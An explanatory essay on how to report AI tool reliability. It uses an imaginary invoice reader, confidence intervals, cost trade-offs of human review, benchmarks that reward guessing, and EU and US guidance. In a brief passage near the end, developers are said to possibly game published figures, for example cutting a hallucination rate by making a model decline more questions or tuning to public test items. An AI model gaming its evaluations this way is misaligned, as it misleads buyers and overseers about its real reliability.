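The figures in this example are imaginary, but a company could collect all of them in a week or two.

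| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | Read 12 fields on each supplier invoice and enter them in the payment system |
| Conditions | English-language invoices from this company's suppliers, as computer files or scans |
| Failure | At least one of the 12 fields is wrong or missing |
| Test | 1,000 invoices picked at random from September and October 2026, with five readings of each |
| Result | About 2 in every 100 invoices have a mistake (20 of 1,000 on the first reading; 95% interval 13 to 31 in 1,000) |
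| Kinds of invoice | Mistakes on 4 of 700 computer-generated invoices, 8 of 250 scanned ones and 8 of 50 handwritten ones |
| Repeats | 964 invoices right on all five readings, 12 wrong on all five, 24 sometimes right and sometimes wrong |
| Severity | 4 of the 20 mistakes would have sent the wrong amount or paid the wrong account |
| Comparison | Clerks who typed in the same invoices made mistakes on 30, of which 2 would have affected a payment |
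| Warnings | The tool marked 60 invoices as doubtful, including 14 of the 20 with mistakes and 3 of the 4 with payment errors |
| Version | Version 4.2, tested on 9 November 2026; repeat the test after any change to the model, the software or the mix of suppliers |

The maker could truthfully advertise this tool as "98% accurate", but a buyer who saw only that figure wouldn't know that the tool gets about one in six handwritten invoices wrong. The breakdown by invoice type also lets buyers estimate their own failure rate. If half of a company's invoices are handwritten, a quarter scanned and a quarter computer-generated, it should expect mistakes on about 9 in 100.

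Mondal and Bhardwaj give an imaginary example of how an average can hide harm. A company is about to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant because it scores 89% on a benchmark and helps people finish their tickets 32% faster. Both figures combine the results of senior, junior and security engineers, who have different goals, and some of them could be worse off with the assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj want AI researchers to agree on reporting standards like those for clinical trials.

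Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. By that rule, a tool that passed every invoice to a person would never fail, so a statement of reliability also has to include how many cases the tool passed on.

Comparing the tool with clerks lets readers judge its 20 mistakes against human performance rather than perfection. The comparison doesn't prove the tool is better, because a gap of 10 mistakes in 1,000 invoices could easily be due to chance, and there are too few payment errors to compare.

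The version matters because a product's name doesn't always identify the model that produced the answers. When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, evaluated Claude Fable 5, the software passed roughly 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis included those answers, so its score reflects both models. Someone using Fable 5 alone could get different results.

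### How to calculate a 95% interval

An interval shows how far the measured rate might be from the true one because the test happened to include some invoices and not others. If a company repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula, for a success rate p measured on n cases, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

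With 980 successes in 1,000 cases, this gives 98% ± 0.9 points. The formula works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. With 49 successes in 50 cases, its upper limit is 102%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z is 1.96.

| Successes | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 | 98% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
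| 980 of 1,000 | 98% | 96.9% to 98.7% |
| 9,800 of 10,000 | 98% | 97.7% to 98.3% |

A maker could advertise the same accuracy after any of these tests, but after the smallest one the tool might still get one invoice in ten wrong.

As with the rule of three, the cases have to be independent, so reading each of the 1,000 invoices five times doesn't make 5,000 cases. Suppose the company in the example had picked 100 suppliers at random and taken ten invoices from each, instead of picking invoices one by one. The test would then be equivalent to about n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent cases, where n is the total number of invoices, m is the number from each supplier, and ρ measures how alike the results for one supplier's invoices are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.3, that is about 270 cases instead of 1,000, and the interval for mistakes widens to between 9 and 45 in 1,000.

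Ignoring how failures cluster in time can create a trend where there may be none. Pan and colleagues analysed how often Waymo's test cars dropped out of autonomous mode per mile between late 2017 and late 2019. A standard model, which treats the events as independent, suggested a slight improvement. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model assumes, and when the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

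A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled for the test. It doesn't account for errors in the answer key, or for a new supplier whose invoices look nothing like those in the test.

### Counts and percentages

People understand some kinds of risk better as counts. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) with problems like the fraud alarm, in which people have to combine a base rate with two error rates. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% when it used counts. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled many such experiments and found a smaller improvement, from about 4% to 24%, so most people still get these problems wrong even with counts.

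This evidence supports using counts for the fraud alarm ("of every 296 invoices it flags, 98 are fraudulent") more than for a single success rate, which requires no such calculation. "About 2 in every 100 invoices have a mistake" also differs from "98% accurate" by mentioning failures instead of successes and specifying that the unit is an invoice. Whether a report gives successes or failures can matter by itself. Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found in 1988 that people rated minced beef more highly when its label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat", though the difference shrank once they had tasted it.

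Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* expresses the failure rate as a count, stating that AI agents "still fail roughly one in three attempts". That wording is easy to understand, but it needs the name of the test. It probably helps to give all the counts in a statement out of the same number, since 6 in 1,000 and 160 in 1,000 are easier to compare than 1 in 175 and 1 in 6.

### How reliable a tool needs to be

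Whether 2 mistakes in 100 are too many depends partly on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues call use with such review *augmentation* and use without it *automation*. They think human review allowed coding assistants to become so popular despite their mistakes. They suggest that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach before moving from an isolated trial to real work.

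Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the same team sent to the US government, adds that the minimum should depend on the job. A customer-service agent that handles money should have to meet a higher standard than an internal research assistant. The team also recommends regular retesting and a way to undo an agent's actions when nobody is there to stop a mistake.

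The team doesn't calculate a minimum for each job, but a company can often work one out from its costs. Suppose it costs £1 of a clerk's time to check an invoice and £2 to type one in from scratch. A clerk who checks an invoice misses one mistake in ten, and a mistake that nobody catches costs £40 on average. Leaving out the price of the tool, 1,000 invoices would cost:

| | Labour | Mistakes left | Cost of mistakes | Total |
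|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | £0 | 20 | £800 | £800 |
| A clerk checks the 60 doubtful invoices | £60 | 7.4 | £296 | £356 |
| A clerk checks every invoice | £1,000 | 2 | £80 | £1,080 |
| A clerk types in every invoice | £2,000 | 30 | £1,200 | £3,200 |

Checking everything costs more here than checking nothing. But if each uncaught mistake cost £400, checking everything would be cheapest, at £1,800, compared with £3,020 for checking only the doubtful invoices.

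In general, a check is worth its cost if

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the checker catches × cost of a mistake > cost of the check.

About 23% of the doubtful invoices have a mistake, so checking one pays if the average mistake costs more than about £5. Among the other invoices, 0.6% have a mistake, so checking one pays only if the average mistake costs more than about £174. Good warnings about which invoices are doubtful can therefore save more money than a small improvement in accuracy.

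The assumption that clerks catch nine mistakes in ten is optimistic for invoices the tool hasn't marked. A clerk would find a mistake in only about one of every 157, and people who rarely find mistakes may stop looking carefully. If clerks caught only half, the £174 would rise to £313. The £40 average also doesn't show how large a rare mistake can be, such as one that sends £50,000 to the wrong account. A company could deal with that separately by having someone check every payment above a certain amount.

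### Why most tests reward guessing

The invoice reader's warnings are useful because the tool can mark a field as doubtful instead of guessing. Many benchmarks discourage models from expressing doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares these benchmarks to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank answer scores zero but a guess might earn points.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that language models still make things up partly because of how benchmarks score their answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only raise the score. Developers choose training data and methods partly to raise benchmark scores, so they favour models that guess. Adding separate tests for invented facts won't change this while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing, so the paper proposes changing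 how those benchmarks are scored.

A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examines ten influential benchmarks. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" can score below an answer with factual errors.

The paper also shows that accuracy can hide a large difference in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to answer every question, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

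The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). An examiner who wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above t should therefore set L to t ÷ (1 − t).

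| Penalty for a wrong answer | Worth answering if the chance of being right is above | Expected score with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026 to see how scoring affects a developer's choices. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced mistakes, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would leave it out. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and the researchers scored the models that way, the safeguard raised every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

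This shows what each scoring rule rewards, but not how developers would respond to a new rule. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy than o4-mini, so release decisions evidently don't depend only on accuracy scores.

Models may also fail to follow the rule they are given. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%, but raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. A model that often declines to answer may therefore be responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to its chance of being right. Larger models declined more often as the stakes rose,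 so Moon's result may not apply to them.

### Who gives credit for "I don't know"

Artificial Analysis uses this kind of scoring in its test of factual knowledge in 42 subjects, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The main score runs from −100 to 100 and penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

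Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version, 68%. Its main score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Fable for its wider knowledge, and otherwise might prefer Gemini.

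The test also counts towards the company's overall ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the score and avoiding hallucinations 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that each made up 6.25% in an earlier version. The current weights still discourage wild guesses. A model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 30% would raise its score by answering another question only if it had more than about a 59% chance of being right.

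Some developers report such figures too. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, which leaves it with a slightly lower net score. If Anthropic had reported only accuracy, the newer model would have looked better than the older one.

### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory. Article 15 requires the maker of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires makers to test such systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require an uncertainty interval or repeated runs, so a maker might comply with a figure from which a buyer can learn little about the system's consistency.

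These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). An invoice reader would probably not count as high-risk.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists four accuracy problems that companies can have when they prepare for the Act: a missing or unsuitable metric, no minimum score, testing only in the laboratory, and no monitoring after release. The paper doesn't accept "better than baseline" as a minimum score, because it gives no absolute level. Experts found 37 gaps in 41 questionnaire answers about nine AI systems, though these also covered robustness, record-keeping and human oversight. Nine systems are too few to show how common such gaps are.

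American guidance is voluntary. It includes the report by Keller and colleagues on benchmark and generalized accuracy, and *TEVV-Athlon*, a 2026 draft from NIST. Pan and colleagues describe the draft as dividing an evaluation into four stages, in which evaluators state their objectives, design tests for the setting, take the measurements, and question what the evidence supports. Researchers at Princeton University have asked NIST for more specific help, including a standard method for repeated tests and guidance on how reliable AI should be in fields such as health care and finance.

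### Methods from reliability engineering

Engineers already have ways to look for failures before a test reveals them. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, they list each way a system could fail, its causes, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that would limit the damage. For the invoice reader, one entry might be an account number misread because of a blurred scan. The sign would be a mismatch with the supplier's record, and the control would be to hold the payment until someone has looked at it.

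*Accelerated testing* exposes a system to difficult conditions more often than normal use does. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this for AI: giving the system more work, feeding it faulty or misleading data, and disrupting its surroundings, such as by making a tool fail. A company could give the invoice reader hundreds of crumpled or blurred scans. This would quickly reveal weaknesses, but the failure rate would be much higher than in daily work, so the company should report that rate separately.

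After release, staff record each failure, find its cause, fix it and measure whether the failure rate falls. Pan and colleagues recommend that companies log both the system's failures and how much work it did. For an agent, they might measure work in hours or tool calls.

Testing alone can't establish the highest levels of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore also analyse the design, which is much harder to do for a language model because even its developers can't trace most of its behaviour to particular parts.

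### Objections to detailed reporting

A chatbot has no fixed operating conditions, so a single failure rate for all its uses would mean little. Its developer can publish separate results for common uses and say which ones it hasn't tested. A company that builds a narrower product on the same model, such as an invoice reader, can describe the operating conditions for that product. The chatbot's developer can also check a random sample of real conversations to measure how often it fails on the mix of questions people currently ask. None of this would cover new uses that appear later.

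Repeated tests also cost money. The *Nature* experiment cost $2,778.56 even though it used short factual questions. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases, so costs rise quickly. Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine tests in its overall ranking only once, and those four make up 45% of the score.

A company can limit the cost of testing by testing more thoroughly only where errors would do more harm. If it costs £1 to check each of 1,000 invoices for the answer key, the invoice test costs about £1,000, plus the price of the readings. The results let the company check only doubtful invoices, which saves £444 per 1,000 invoices compared with checking none and £724 compared with checking all. At 500 invoices a day, the test would pay for itself within a week. A small firm with 20 invoices a month couldn't justify the expense and would have to depend on the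 maker's figures, which is a good reason to require makers to publish more of them.

Developers may also learn to improve the published figures without improving the product. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this could create a false sense of security, and that companies might use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. A developer could lower a hallucination rate just by making the model decline more questions, but publishing accuracy alongside the rate makes this harder to hide.

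Keeping some test questions secret also helps, because developers can't tune their models to them. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in its knowledge test. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated and differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there was little sign that developers had tuned their models to the public questions. Developers could still do so in future, but buyers can guard against this by testing a tool on their own invoices, which no developer has seen.

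The hardest objection to answer is that few people will read the details. In the experiments on stated accuracy, people barely reacted to large differences in a single number, so a page of numbers may do no better. One answer is to put the most important sentence first ("About 2 in every 100 invoices have a mistake, but about 16 in every 100 handwritten ones do") and put the details after it for those who need them. A finance director, an auditor or an insurer can use the full statement to set rules for everyone else. A clerk processing invoices doesn't need to read any of it if the software holds back doubtful ones until someone has checked them.
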